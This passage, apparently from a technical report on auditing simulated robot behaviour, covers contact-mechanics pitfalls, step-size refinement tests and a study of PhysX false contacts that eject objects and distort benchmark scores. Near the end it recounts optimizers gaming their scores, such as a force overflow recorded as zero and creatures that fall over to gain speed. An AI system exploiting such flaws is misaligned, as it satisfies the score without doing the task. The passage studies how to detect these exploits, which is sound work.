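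Friction this strong is unusual, but the threshold depends on the shape of the body. *Dynamics beyond dynamic jam* cites earlier work arguing that motion towards the paradox's critical point is generic in two-dimensional mechanical systems with one frictional contact, not confined to a few odd mechanisms. Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, also stress that the paradox is widespread. They report that the problem of predicting the motion has been solved only for restricted two-dimensional cases with single contact points.

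Várkonyi (2016), in *Dynamics of mechanical systems with multiple sliding contacts*, found cases where a body with several sliding contacts has no solution and impulses do not fully resolve the problem. He sees this as further evidence that rigid-body mechanics with contact and friction cannot become a complete and consistent theory.

### How the solver picks one of several answers

The equations for a single step can also lack a solution. According to Beker and colleagues, a solution is guaranteed if some motion opens every contact at once, with each contact separating faster than μ times its sliding speed. A box on a table meets this condition because it can move straight up. A body wedged between opposing contacts may not, as with the peg in Kurtz and Castro's gripper, which cannot move away from both fingers at once.

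With friction, a step can also have several solutions that lead to different motions. Which one the solver returns usually depends on its starting guess and the order in which it processes the contacts. Many solvers start from the forces of the previous step, and halving the step size changes those forces. Runs at three step sizes can therefore produce different valid motions even if each solves its equations exactly.

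Contact forces can be ambiguous even when the motion is not. If a box weighing 40 newtons stands on four corners, 10 newtons on each corner keeps it at rest, and so does 20 newtons on each of two diagonally opposite corners. A score that depends only on the box's position is unaffected. But a score that penalizes the largest contact force may never converge as the step shrinks, and neither may the behaviour of a policy that takes the forces at a robot's feet as input.

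Simulators can make the answer unique by changing the contact law. MuJoCo makes every contact slightly soft, which Beker and colleagues show always leaves exactly one solution per step. However, a held object then slowly slips, however firmly the fingers press. Having a unique answer at each step also doesn't ensure that the answers approach the intended physics as the step shrinks.

### What the convergence theorems cover

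Mathematicians have proved that some methods for rigid contact do converge. The proofs allow velocities to jump, so an impact without collision counts as a solution. In 1998, David Stewart proved convergence for a time-stepping scheme with friction, a single contact and no bouncing. His result also shows that Painlevé's examples have solutions once impulses are allowed. In 2006, Mihai Anitescu proved a similar result for a convex method that handles many contacts, provided the bodies are not wedged. In that method, sliding bodies hover at a gap that shrinks to zero as the step does.

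Both theorems guarantee only that, among ever smaller step sizes, some subsequence gives results that approach a solution. The full sequence may not converge. Suppose a rod's tip lifts off at steps of 4, 1 and 0.25 ms, jams at steps of 2, 0.5 and 0.125 ms, and keeps alternating as the step shrinks. The lift-off runs could approach one valid solution and the jamming runs another, which would satisfy the theorems even though the full sequence never converges.

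This weakness is hard to avoid when the equations have several solutions, because a numerical method has no basis for selecting one. If the solution is unique, all subsequences must have the same limit, so the whole series converges. An auditor usually can't establish uniqueness for a complicated robot. Several runs that agree are still useful evidence, but without uniqueness the theorems don't guarantee that the whole series converges.

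The theorems also assume that the program solves each step's equations exactly. They do not cover a simulator that makes a fixed number of passes, as the barbell example suggests, or one whose separation speeds grow as 1/h.

### The order in which impacts happen

Nearly simultaneous impacts cause a related problem. Suppose the barbell lands slightly tilted, with its left foot 0.1 mm lower. If the simulator treats the landings as separate impacts, the arithmetic is the same as for one solver pass. The left foot lands first and stops, which slows the right foot to 0.5 m/s. The right foot lands 0.2 ms later and stops, which makes the left foot rise at 0.25 m/s. If the right foot is lower, it rises instead.

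With a step of 1 ms, the simulator lets both feet fall at full speed until the end of the step, so both land within the same step about nine times in ten, and an accurate solver stops both. With a step of 0.01 ms, the simulator computes two separate impacts, and the barbell rocks. For this tilt, the barbell still rocks at finer steps, but for a smaller tilt, the change from stopping to rocking occurs at a smaller step. As the tilt approaches zero, the left foot rises if the tilt is to one side and the right foot rises if it is to the other, so no single outcome for the level landing agrees with both.

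When a walking robot's heel and toe land almost together, the resulting motion can depend on which impact comes first. The roboticists Mathew Halm and Michael Posa treat the outcome of simultaneous impacts as a set of possible velocities instead of a single one. A behaviour that relies on one particular order is therefore fragile in a way that a smaller time step can't resolve. An auditor can learn more by tilting the starting pose a fraction of a degree in each direction.

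### Compliant contact and its price

The usual remedy is to give up perfect rigidity. If the floor pushes back like a spring, the force depends on how far the bodies overlap. Friction needs a similar change, because in the ordinary law it can take any value up to a limit while two surfaces stick, and it reverses abruptly when the sliding direction does. Regularized friction replaces this jump with a steep but continuous curve. Kurtz and Castro use

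f = μ · N · v / √(v² + v_s²)

where v is the sliding speed, f acts against the sliding, and v_s is a small speed that sets how steep the curve is. (They extend the formula to allow for stronger friction when surfaces stick.) The present state then determines every force, and the result is a system of ordinary differential equations. With smooth enough forces, such a system has exactly one solution from each starting state.

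Painlevé's rod shows what changes. Let δ be the depth of the tip in a floor of stiffness k. With μ = 1.5 and a mass of 1 kg, the depth obeys

δ″ = 10 + 0.2 · k · δ

so the tip digs in at an accelerating rate until the sliding stops, and then the floor pushes it out. For k = 10⁵ newtons per metre, the growth has a time constant of 7 ms. For 10⁷ it is 0.7 ms. The stiffer the floor, the more closely this brief spike resembles an impulse. Champneys and Várkonyi report that taking the stiffness to infinity in this way, and allowing impacts without collision, resolves the single-contact paradoxes in two dimensions except in borderline cases.

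The drawback is that the simulator has to resolve the spikes. The friction law has the same difficulty. At low speeds, friction damps a sliding body's velocity at a rate of μg/v_s, so an explicit integrator is stable only if its step is below 2v_s/(μg). The table gives this limit for settings that Kurtz and Castro list, with μ = 0.5. This law never lets an object stick completely, so the last column gives how far it creeps in 10 seconds under a sideways push of half the maximum friction force.

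| Setting | v_s | Largest stable explicit step | Creep in 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENIC | 0.1 mm/s | 0.04 ms | 0.6 mm |
| Simbody (default) | 1 cm/s | 4 ms | 5.8 cm |
| Hyfydy, MSC Adams | 10 cm/s | 40 ms | 58 cm |

Simbody and Hyfydy simulate human and animal movement, and MSC Adams is a commercial engineering tool. The creep comes from the equations, so shrinking the step doesn't remove it. A user who wants less creep has to change the equations, and then needs smaller steps or an implicit integrator to solve them.

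CENIC reduces this computation by treating contact forces implicitly. Kurtz and Castro dropped 20 objects into a bin and raised the contact stiffness from 10² to 10¹⁶ newtons per metre, far stiffer than steel. Over 10 seconds of simulated time, the number of steps rose only from 585 to 2,140 and the computing time from 0.22 to 2.83 seconds. In a similar test with a stiffness of 10⁵, none of the four conventional error-controlled integrators ran as fast as real time.

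### What CENIC claims and what it assumes

Kurtz and Castro claim that CENIC is consistent with its continuous-time model. They argue that each approximation in a step of size h, such as calculating friction from the normal force at the start of the step, causes an error proportional to h² or smaller. Each simulated second takes 1/h steps, so the total error over a fixed length of time shrinks in proportion to h. They sketch a proof that custom controllers and forces preserve this property, but only for a simplified system, and they rely on earlier work for the contact part.

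A consistent method can still need a very small tolerance to reproduce all the physics. Kurtz and Castro simulated a 1 kg block on an oscillating conveyor belt, with a friction coefficient of 1.0 for sticking and 0.5 for sliding. At an accuracy of 10⁻⁵, the simulation showed the block catching on the belt at low speed. The sudden jump in force when sliding ended appeared only at 10⁻⁸.

The claim assumes that contact forces vary continuously with the state. According to Kurtz and Castro, smooth shapes such as spheres and capsules meet this condition with point contacts. Other shapes meet it if the simulator uses their hydroelastic model, which spreads the pressure over a contact patch. A box with point contacts can violate it, because the contact point may jump from one corner to another as the box tilts.

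The paper's continuous-time model also includes links that always hold, such as welds, but not joint end stops. The paper notes that end stops cause sudden velocity jumps and pose the same class of problem as rigid contact. CENIC replaces each stop with a spring whose stiffness grows as 1/h² as the step h shrinks. The consistency claim doesn't directly cover a robot that gains its score by slamming a joint into its stop.

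Controllers and other added forces must respond smoothly, without jumps or kinks. Kurtz and Castro's suction gripper breaks this condition because its pull has a kink at a distance of 4 cm. A kink is usually harmless for a first-order method, but a jump is not. The output of a learned policy that decides 50 times per second jumps every 20 ms. That output is constant between decisions, so the auditor can largely avoid the problem by making the integrator end a step exactly at each decision.

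## How can the effect of the step be told apart from chaos and chance?

When an auditor reruns a behaviour at a smaller physics step, the robot will usually end up somewhere else, even if the behaviour doesn't depend on numerical error. Contact can magnify a difference of a thousandth of a millimetre until two runs are very different, and many policies choose their actions partly at random. The auditor therefore needs to know how much the outcome varies when the step stays the same.

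### Why contact drives two runs apart

A ball of radius 5 cm bounces between fixed balls of the same size without losing speed, travelling 50 cm between collisions. If its paths in two simulations are 1 micrometre apart sideways at the first collision, it touches the fixed ball at slightly different points, where the surface faces slightly different directions. The outgoing paths differ in direction by twice the angle between these surface directions, so after 50 cm they are 11 micrometres apart.

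Each further collision multiplies the gap by about 11. After five collisions the gap is about 16 cm, which is wider than a ball, so the next collision may happen in one simulation and not in the other. Halving the original difference delays this by less than a third of a collision.

On a flat floor the gap would stay at 1 micrometre, but a small difference can still change which face a flat-sided body lands on. Chung and Pollard (2016), in *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, rolled a cube with 1 m sides over one of its edges. On level ground the cube should tip onto its next face if it starts rotating faster than 2.4688 radians per second, and fall back otherwise. Starting speeds of 2.468 and 2.470 differ by less than 0.1% but should leave the cube on different faces.

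Chung and Pollard also rolled the cube down 31 slopes, from 0 to 30 degrees, in several engines with a 1 ms step. A steeper slope should never produce fewer rolls. In Bullet, the cube suddenly lost most of its rotation at the first landing on the 26-degree slope, and in ODE it rolled twice on the 21-degree slope, where one roll was correct. They conclude that in common engines a small change at the start can lead to a different sequence of contacts and a vastly different result. ODE and DART responded most smoothly in their second, more complex test but had not been close to the exact answer in the first, so a smooth response is poor evidence of accuracy.

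Contact can also shrink the differences between runs. When the rolling cube lands on its next face, it keeps only a quarter of its rotation speed, because angular momentum is conserved. Any small difference in speed between two runs shrinks by the same factor. Whether the runs separate depends on how much such landings shrink their differences and how much other collisions magnify them.

### How much agreement a smaller step buys

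Suppose the gap between a simulated run and the exact solution grows on average by a factor of e^(λt) in t seconds. A gap that starts at ε reaches a size Δ after

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε)

With a first-order method, ε is proportional to the step, so halving the step adds ln 2/λ to T. For λ = 5 per second, that is 0.14 s. Later steps add errors too, but those are proportional to the step as well, so halving it still adds the same amount to T.

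The table assumes that the error is 1 mm at a step of 5 ms and that the auditor counts two runs as different when they are 1 cm apart.

| Step | Initial error | Time until the gap is 1 cm | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 1 mm | 0.46 s | 1 |
| 2.5 ms | 0.5 mm | 0.60 s | 2 |
| 0.5 ms | 0.1 mm | 0.92 s | 10 |
| 0.05 ms | 0.01 mm | 1.38 s | 100 |
| 0.005 ms | 0.001 mm | 1.84 s | 1,000 |

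Ten times the computing time extends the agreement by less than half a second. The last row is also near the round-off limit of single-precision numbers. Double precision has a smaller rounding error, but at this growth rate even that error reaches 1 cm after about 6 s.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast runs of trained policies diverge in seven simulated control tasks. They started runs 10⁻⁴ units apart and followed them for 1,000 control steps, shrinking the gap back to its original size every 10 steps so that it stayed small enough to measure growth properly. The average logarithm of the growth is the Lyapunov exponent. For policies trained with the Dreamer V3 algorithm, it was 0.17 per control step for a two-legged body standing, 0.16 for walking and 0.13 for running. Differences therefore doubled every four or five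 control steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. If a control step lasted 25 ms, an exponent of 0.13 per step would be about 5 per second.

In the walking task, Young and Pugeault changed the initial angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees. The runs separated after about 50 control steps, and their total reward varied significantly. Growth at 0.16 per step would turn a change of 0.0005 degrees into about 1.6 degrees in that time. This comparison is rough because the walking policy in this test came from a different learning algorithm.

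The exponent depends on the policy as well as the body. With no actions, it was zero in every task. In the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three learning algorithms produced policies with negative exponents, so small differences died out. For such policies, an auditor can directly compare the trajectories at two step sizes. Young and Pugeault also trained policies with a penalty on divergence, and the exponent for standing fell from 0.17 to 0.07 while the reward stayed almost the same. Two policies with nearly equal scores can therefore differ a lot in how long their trajectories at the original and smaller steps stay close, so it makes sense to measure the exponent of the policy under audit.

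The trajectories can still show convergence if the auditor compares them over a short enough time. Erez and colleagues restarted their coarse runs from points along a fine reference run because, they explain, once a run has left the reference, further deviation may be physically correct, especially in a nearly chaotic system. Atmospheric modellers also compare coarse runs with a fine one, but Wan et al. (2015) caution that approaching the fine run is necessary but not sufficient for convergence to the true solution.

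### Comparing outcomes over many runs

Over longer times, the auditor has to compare distributions of outcomes. Weather forecasters already use ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. *Time-step sensitivity of nonlinear atmospheric models* (Teixeira, Reynolds and Judd, 2005) covers both ensemble design and sensitivity to the time step.

Suppose a simulated walker covers 8.0 m on average in 100 runs that start from slightly different poses, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. At a quarter of the time step, another 100 runs average 7.7 m with the same standard deviation. The standard error of the difference between the averages is 1.5 · √(2/100), or 0.21 m, so the 0.3 m drop could easily be chance. A drop to 5.0 m would be 14 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Comparing just one run at each step is much less informative, because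 two runs at the same step typically differ by about 2 m.

Comparing distributions works if the distribution converges as the step shrinks, even though the individual runs don't. Convergence isn't guaranteed for a contact simulator, so testing three step sizes is as useful for a distribution as it is for a single number.

The energy check from an earlier section works even in a single run, because chaos can change where a body ends up but cannot explain energy that no motor, spring or fall supplied.

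### A can that leaves its basket at 22 m/s

Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a tool that attaches to a robot benchmark's own evaluation script, to find out which failures come from the simulator. Most of their results come from RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, which runs on Nvidia's PhysX engine with a 4 ms physics step. Their main test policy, LingBot-VA, predicts future video together with the robot's actions.

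In one episode, LingBot-VA places a can inside a basket and lets go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s while no part of the robot touches it. The 10 g can gains 2.4 joules, enough to lift it about 24 m. It flies out of the basket, and the benchmark counts a failure. The jump falls between two camera frames, so video can't show the cause.

SimuGuard records the motor commands before every physics step, and the position, velocity and contacts of every body after it. It treats an object as suspicious if the object has touched something in the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 cm within 240 ms, either in free flight or in violent contact with its container. SimuGuard discards events that gravity could explain, where the peak speed is at most 1.5 times the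 speed of a free fall from the same height. It also discards events where the robot moved the object by pushing another body, such as the basket.

Five robotics engineers watched clips from the can task without knowing where each came from. They judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, and none of 20 clips the researchers had chosen as difficult negative cases. But on two other benchmarks, a reviewer found a real artifact in only 26% and 30% of the flagged episodes they checked, so there the flags are useful only for selecting episodes for a person to watch.

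The next check is an exact replay, described in an earlier section. Chaos multiplies differences, and a replay that matches the recording in every digit leaves no differences to multiply. PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch, and runs that start from a saved state drift by millimetres to centimetres, so SimuGuard always replays from the beginning. In a fresh process, it reproduced 96 failed episodes, or 2.42 million physics steps, without deviation. On LIBERO, a benchmark that uses MuJoCo, all 400 episodes matched. When the researchers left out the solver's recorded starting guess, none of the 33 episodes they tried matched.

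### Why the change has to come late

Zhou and colleagues then repeated episodes with one setting changed, either from the first physics step or from 0.1 s before the first artifact. They confirmed that each replay with the late switch was identical to the recording up to the switch. Chaos has little effect in the remaining 0.1 s, because at a growth rate of 5 per second a difference grows by a factor of only 1.6.

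In the can task, 23 of 90 episodes failed, and 21 of those failures contained an artifact. The table shows how many failures became successes. The peak speeds are medians over all 37 episodes with an artifact, 16 of which succeeded.

| Change | From the first step: rescued, with artifact (of 21) | From the first step: rescued, no artifact (of 2) | Late switch: rescued (of 21) | Late switch: peak speed |
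|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 19 | 2 | 18 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 17 | 2 | 14 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver passes | 14 | 1 | 12 | 11.20 m/s |
| Can's own speed capped at 2 m/s | 14 | 0 | Not reported | Not reported |

When applied from the first step, the first three changes also rescued failures that had no artifact to remove. These settings act on every ordinary contact, including the grasp, so they slightly alter the robot's grip, and the difference has many seconds to grow before the robot reaches the basket. In four replays with altered collision code, the simulation diverged from the recording between steps 3,499 and 5,322, while the artifact came near step 11,000, more than 20 seconds later. By then the replay is effectively a new attempt at the task, which can succeed for reasons unrelated to the change.

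Capping the can's own speed, by contrast, has no effect until the can moves fast, so it leaves the grasp and the carrying motion unchanged. It rescued neither of the two failures that had no artifact. Two episodes are too few to estimate how often false rescues happen, but they show why a rescue can't identify the cause of a failure when the change applies from the first step.

The same drift can turn successes into failures. Zhou and colleagues replayed all 260 LingBot-VA episodes from five tasks with the altered collision code on from the start. Of the 197 episodes that had originally succeeded with no flagged artifact, 27 failed in the replay. An open-loop replay at a smaller physics step would also change every contact from the start, so a similar rate of new failures would not necessarily point to an exploit.

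A refinement test can use the late switch. If the engine allows the step to change during a run, the auditor replays the episode at the original step until shortly before the suspicious moment and then continues at the smaller step. The switch can disturb the solver, so the auditor should also make it in episodes without a suspicious moment, as a control. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of control for a brief cap on the separation speed, and none of the 133 outcomes changed.

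Even with the late switch, the number of rescues is a weak measure, because an ejected can sometimes falls back into the basket. With more solver passes, 12 of the 21 failures became successes, but the can still left at a median peak speed of 11 m/s, so the extra passes did not cure the fault.

### An overlap that did not exist

In the 99 artifacts on the can task, PhysX registered a median overlap of 21.5 mm between can and basket at the moment of ejection, although the can had moved less than 1 mm in that step. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces that supposedly overlapped were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began.

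The error comes from the routine that finds the closest points between two convex shapes. It builds triangles from candidate points and keeps the part nearest to the other shape. If a triangle is so thin that its area is almost zero, the arithmetic becomes unreliable, so the routine falls back to one of its edges. PhysX 5.3.1 treats a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

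with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, so the rule rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², whatever its shape. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm is well shaped but fails the test. Triangles on the small pieces that make up a thin basket wall can easily be this small.

After a rejection, the routine can stop early with points that are not the closest. The collision code then picks a face on the far side of a piece and measures from there, so it reports the gap plus the piece's thickness as the overlap depth. The solver removes the whole false overlap within one step, which throws the can out.

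PhysX 5.4.0 uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶ instead, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². Zhou and colleagues ran the collision code on the recorded positions outside the simulator. The old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts they tested. The new one produced none of them and left the depth of four real contacts unchanged.

To test how engines respond to an overlap of this size, they released the can from 300 positions in the basket, nearly all with a real overlap. PhysX with RoboTwin's settings ejected the can in 91% of cases, at a median speed of 8.77 m/s. With more solver passes, it still ejected the can in 90% of cases, and the median speed rose to 16.78 m/s. Capping the separation speed at 0.1 m/s stopped all ejections. MuJoCo's default contact, which removes the overlap over many steps, ejected the can in 5% of cases.

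So an auditor who tightened the solver would have seen a more violent ejection. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the increase, but it would fit a solver like the one in the *Isaac Gym* paper, where more passes shorten the effective step and so raise the separation speed.

Zhou and colleagues varied solver and contact settings but not the physics step, so their study is not a refinement test. The threshold contains lengths but no time step, so there is no particular reason to expect a smaller step to remove the false contact. If the solver still removed the overlap in one step, the can would leave faster, as the last section explained.

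### What the ejections did to the scores

The failures that contained an artifact were concentrated in five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes in those tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. In the other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one.

To correct the score, Zhou and colleagues replayed each affected episode with the ejected object's separation speed capped at 1 m/s, from 0.1 s before the artifact to 0.2 s after it. Of the 40 failures that contained an artifact, 21 became successes, while 10 of the 19 affected successes became failures. This net gain of 11 successes raised the success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. Assuming the tool missed no artifact that mattered, the true rate without ejections could be anywhere from 75.8%, if every affected episode failed, to 98.5%, if every one succeeded.

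The lost successes don't prove that those episodes succeeded because of the error. The replay applies recorded actions, and the later ones may no longer suit the object's position after a gentler separation. With the cap left on for whole new episodes, LingBot-VA fell from 18 successes in 20 to 10 on one basket task, so the cap apparently changed ordinary contacts that the task needed.

None of this shows that the policies learned to exploit the artifacts. More of the affected episodes failed than succeeded, and RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, had the same problem. On the can task, 16 of the 22 failed demonstrations contained an ejection, and 13 of those 16 succeeded with the cap on. The study therefore measures errors that policies ran into by accident. A reward for throwing distance would favour such errors, and the same recordings and replays would be just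 as useful for catching an optimizer that exploited them.

Among the other benchmarks, artifacts were rare on the two that use MuJoCo. SimuGuard found them in 2 of 400 episodes on one and 5 of 300 on the other, none faster than 1.6 m/s. RoboDojo, which runs PhysX on GPUs, also produced false contacts in thin walls, but the triangle threshold does not cause them.

### Eight seeds against two

The cleaner experiment is to repair the collision code and run the policy again. Zhou and colleagues changed only the threshold in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and ran 20 new episodes of each of the five container tasks. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 of 100 in the released engine. The repair made almost no difference on 39 other tasks, with 719 successes in 780 episodes compared with 721 in the released engine.

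A random seed fixes the starting scene, so the two engines can be compared on the same seeds. They share only 83 scored seeds, because RoboTwin skips any seed on which its scripted demonstration fails, and the demonstration doesn't always give the same result on a given seed. Of those 83, the policy succeeded in both engines on 73, only in the repaired engine on 8, and only in the released engine on 2.

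McNemar's test uses only the 10 seeds with different outcomes. If the repair made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favour either engine, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

p = 2 · (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 0.11

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 0, 1 or 2 of the 10 seeds can favour the released engine. A split this uneven would turn up by chance about once in nine tries, which is suggestive but not convincing. With 15 seeds and the same proportions, the split would be 12 to 3 and p would be 0.035.

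Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives p = 0.018 for 98 of 100 against 89 of 100. This result looks stronger than the paired one because it includes the 17 seeds in each engine that were not scored in the other. The policy succeeded on all 17 in the repaired engine and on 14 in the released one. But the demonstrations determined which seeds were used in each engine, so these seeds differed, and some may have been easier than others. The paired result is more trustworthy, although it uses less of the data.

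Counting the ejections gives a much clearer answer than comparing scores. They occurred in 12 of 100 episodes in the released engine and in none of 100 in the repaired one. By the same test, the probability of a difference that large would be about 0.0003 if ejections were equally likely in both engines. Scores are noisier because a policy can fail for other reasons and an ejected can may fall back into its basket.

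Scoring more seeds also helps. HyVLA, a second policy, first scored 94 of 100 in the repaired engine and 90 in the released one. Of the 83 seeds the two runs shared, it succeeded on 7 only in the repaired engine and on 4 only in the released one, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues then ran it on 200 more seeds in each engine, and it succeeded 196 times in the repaired engine and 179 times in the released one. They do not report the split by seed. If both engines scored the same 200 seeds, the least favourable split for the repair is 21 to 4, which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

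They also compared five models' simulated results with their results on a real robot. The models' ranking in the released engine correlated only weakly with their ranking on the robot (0.40, where 1 is a perfect match), while in the repaired engine the correlation was 0.97. Five models is a small sample, and four of them had between 20 and 24 successes in 30 real trials, so their true order is uncertain. HyVLA's later score of 196 out of 200 would also move it up from fourth place in the repaired simulation.

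### How much changes when nothing changes

LingBot-VA samples its actions at random, so its results vary even with the same scene and engine. Zhou and colleagues ran the can task three times with 30 scored seeds each and counted 23, 24 and 20 successes. Fifteen of the 37 different seeds succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Because of this variation, rerunning the policy in closed loop on this task at a smaller step would change the outcome of many seeds even if the step had no effect. A seed with mixed results in three runs gives different outcomes in two of the three possible pairs, so if every seed had run three times, about 27% would change between any two runs. A change in 8 of 30 outcomes at a smaller step would therefore not be evidence that the step had an effect. The total number of successes varies less, because changes in opposite directions cancel, but with a success rate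 of 74% the difference between two runs of 30 episodes has a standard deviation of about 3.4 successes. A loss of fewer than about seven successes is therefore compatible with chance.

The can task is unusually variable. Two passes over 40 other RoboTwin tasks had 675 seeds in common, and 629 of those (93%) had the same outcome in both. The second pass used different graphics processors and newer versions of the benchmark code, which may explain some of the 7% that differed. This is a reason to rerun the baseline on the same machine and software as the audit.

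Fixing the policy's random numbers removes some of the variation, and Zhou and colleagues did this when they compared the released and repaired engines. But the policy's actions also depend on what it observes. Once the physics differs slightly, the observations differ too, and the same random numbers lead to different actions.

Another of their experiments shows how much outcomes can change on a rerun with the same physics. They replayed each of the 21 can failures that contained an artifact up to 1 s before the artifact, then let the policy take over. With unchanged physics, 10 of the 21 succeeded, and with the can's speed capped at 2 m/s, 15 did. Seven episodes succeeded only with the cap and two only without it, and their McNemar test gave p = 0.18. Without the unchanged runs, all 15 successes would have looked like the effect of the cap.

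## Can behaviour pass the refinement test and still be an exploit?

Behaviour can pass the refinement test and still be an exploit, because the test reveals only errors that change when the physics step changes. An exploit can depend on an error that is the same at every step size, or on one that happens to be the same at the step sizes the auditor chose. If the optimizer discarded every candidate that failed the test, any exploits that remain are ones the test misses.

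### A simulator that converges to a hovering box

MuJoCo and SAP, a contact solver in the Drake simulator, replace the exact contact equations with a convex problem so that each time step has a unique solution. *Irrotational Contact Fields* (Castro, Han and Masterjohn, 2023) traces gliding, the hovering of sliding objects, to this replacement, which makes the force pushing the surfaces apart depend on the sliding speed.

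Suppose the floor pushes like a spring of stiffness k with a damper. Write φ for the gap between the surfaces (negative if they overlap), v_n for the speed at which they separate, and τ_d for the strength of the damping, expressed as a time. The solver uses the gap at the end of the step, φ + h·v_n, so the force is

N = k · [−φ − (h + τ_d) · v_n]

The convex version puts v_n − μ·v_t in place of v_n, where v_t is the sliding speed and μ the friction coefficient. The floor then responds as if the sliding object were also moving down into it at μ times its sliding speed. For an object that slides level, v_n is zero and

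N = k · [−φ + μ · (h + τ_d) · v_t]

The force is therefore positive even when the surfaces are apart, until the gap reaches

φ = μ · (h + τ_d) · v_t

Castro and colleagues give this height for SAP. Without damping, it shrinks to zero as the step does, so a refinement test would expose it. In their example, an object pushed at 1 m/s with μ = 1 and a 10 ms step hovers 1 cm above the surface. With damping, a height of μ·τ_d·v_t remains at every step size. They say MuJoCo's contact model has the same flaw.

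A simulated box that slides at 1 m/s with μ = 1 and a damping time of 10 ms hovers 15 mm above the floor with a time step of 5 ms, 12.5 mm with 2.5 ms and 11.25 mm with 1.25 ms. The convergence ratio R is 0.5, the observed order is exactly 1, and Richardson extrapolation gives 10 mm, so the simulation converges to a box that still hovers above the floor. If the task were to slide the box across a floor with ridges 8 mm high, the box could clear them at every step size.

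Castro and colleagues measured the effect with a 1 kg box on a conveyor belt that moved back and forth once per second. The belt's peak acceleration was slightly more than friction could give the box, so the box alternated between sticking and sliding. They simulated it at steps of 50, 10 and 2 ms and compared each path with a reference run. SAP's error stopped shrinking at the smallest step. This was visible only because the reference came from a different contact model. SAP would have seemed to converge normally if they had compared it with a finer SAP run.

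Castro and colleagues' remedy is their reference model, Lagged, which calculates friction in each step from the normal force of the previous step. The two forces then no longer depend on each other within a step, so sliding speed doesn't affect the normal force and nothing hovers. The drawback is a delay in the friction force. In a simulation of a rod that slides at 10 m/s until it jams into the ground, Lagged had the largest error of their three models at the coarsest step, and it missed impacts at steps above 1 ms. At smaller steps, its error shrank in proportion to the step. Lagged still suits an auditor better, because a refinement test can detect its error but couldn't detect the hovering.

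Their third model, Similar, has a different flaw that also persists at every step size: its contacts become stiffer as objects slide faster. In one test, a simulated robot hand moved a bronze rod in a circle, faster in each run, and the researchers measured how long the hand kept its grip. At a 10 ms step, the integration error made the rod fall too early and the extra stiffness made it fall too late, so these errors partly cancelled. At 0.2 ms, the integration error had almost gone, and the stiffness alone caused an error of about 30%. Refinement can therefore remove an error that was compensating for another.

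An auditor who has to use SAP can reduce the damping as well as the time step. Halving τ_d halves the height that remains, so an outcome that depends on gliding will change. Because this also alters the modelled physics, a changed outcome is a reason to inspect the gap but doesn't prove that the behaviour is an exploit.

The effect is well documented. Castro and colleagues, as well as Kurtz and Castro, cite an earlier report that it made convex models inadequate for simulating four-legged robots. An optimizer that exploits the effect is so far only a possibility.

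### Errors that every step size reproduces

Gliding is a borderline case because the hovering follows from the solver's own equations. Ordinary modelling errors are simpler. An object can rest on a slope if the tangent of the slope's angle is at most the friction coefficient. If the simulator uses a coefficient of 1.0 and the real surface has 0.5, a simulated robot can stand on a 40-degree slope, whereas a real one would begin to slide at 27 degrees. Changing the time step doesn't affect this. Similarly, if the user has switched off contact between a robot's legs to save computing time, a gait in which the legs pass through each other works just as well at 0.005 ms as at 5 ms.

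The softness of contact can matter as much. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the time constant of MuJoCo's contacts from the default 20 ms to 8 ms, the share of cans ejected from the basket rose from 5% to 42%. A refinement test keeps the time constant fixed, so a behaviour that succeeds only because the default contacts are so soft would probably succeed at every step size.

Lehman and colleagues report two exploits that refining the time step might not detect. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to find control software that would brake an aircraft as it landed on a carrier, with a score that penalized large forces. Evolution quickly found nearly perfect solutions, which produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the program recorded it as zero. The account doesn't link the overflow to a time step. In the second case, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for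 low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point because the energy model had no rule against it. After the physicists added one, the next result violated another physical law. The search compared static arrangements, so there was no time step to refine.

In neither case did anyone run a refinement test, so it is an inference that the exploits would have passed one.

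Some exploits involve no simulation error. Karl Sims scored his first walking creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. Falling is correct physics, so the fault was in the score, and Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

### Two step sizes that make the same mistake

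The difference between two runs is an estimate of the numerical error, and it can be zero when the error is large. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate

x′ = 1 − cos(4πt/h)

The rate swings between 0 and 2 and averages 1, so x grows by h in every interval of length h. Explicit Euler evaluates the rate at the start of each step. With steps of h, that means t = 0, h, 2h and so on, when the cosine is 1 and the rate is 0. With steps of h/2, the rate is also 0 at the extra evaluations. In both runs, x never changes, so the estimated error is zero even though the true error is the entire change in x.

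Steps of h/3 expose the mistake. The three readings are 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and their sum multiplied by h/3 is h, the correct value. Steps of h/4 also give h.

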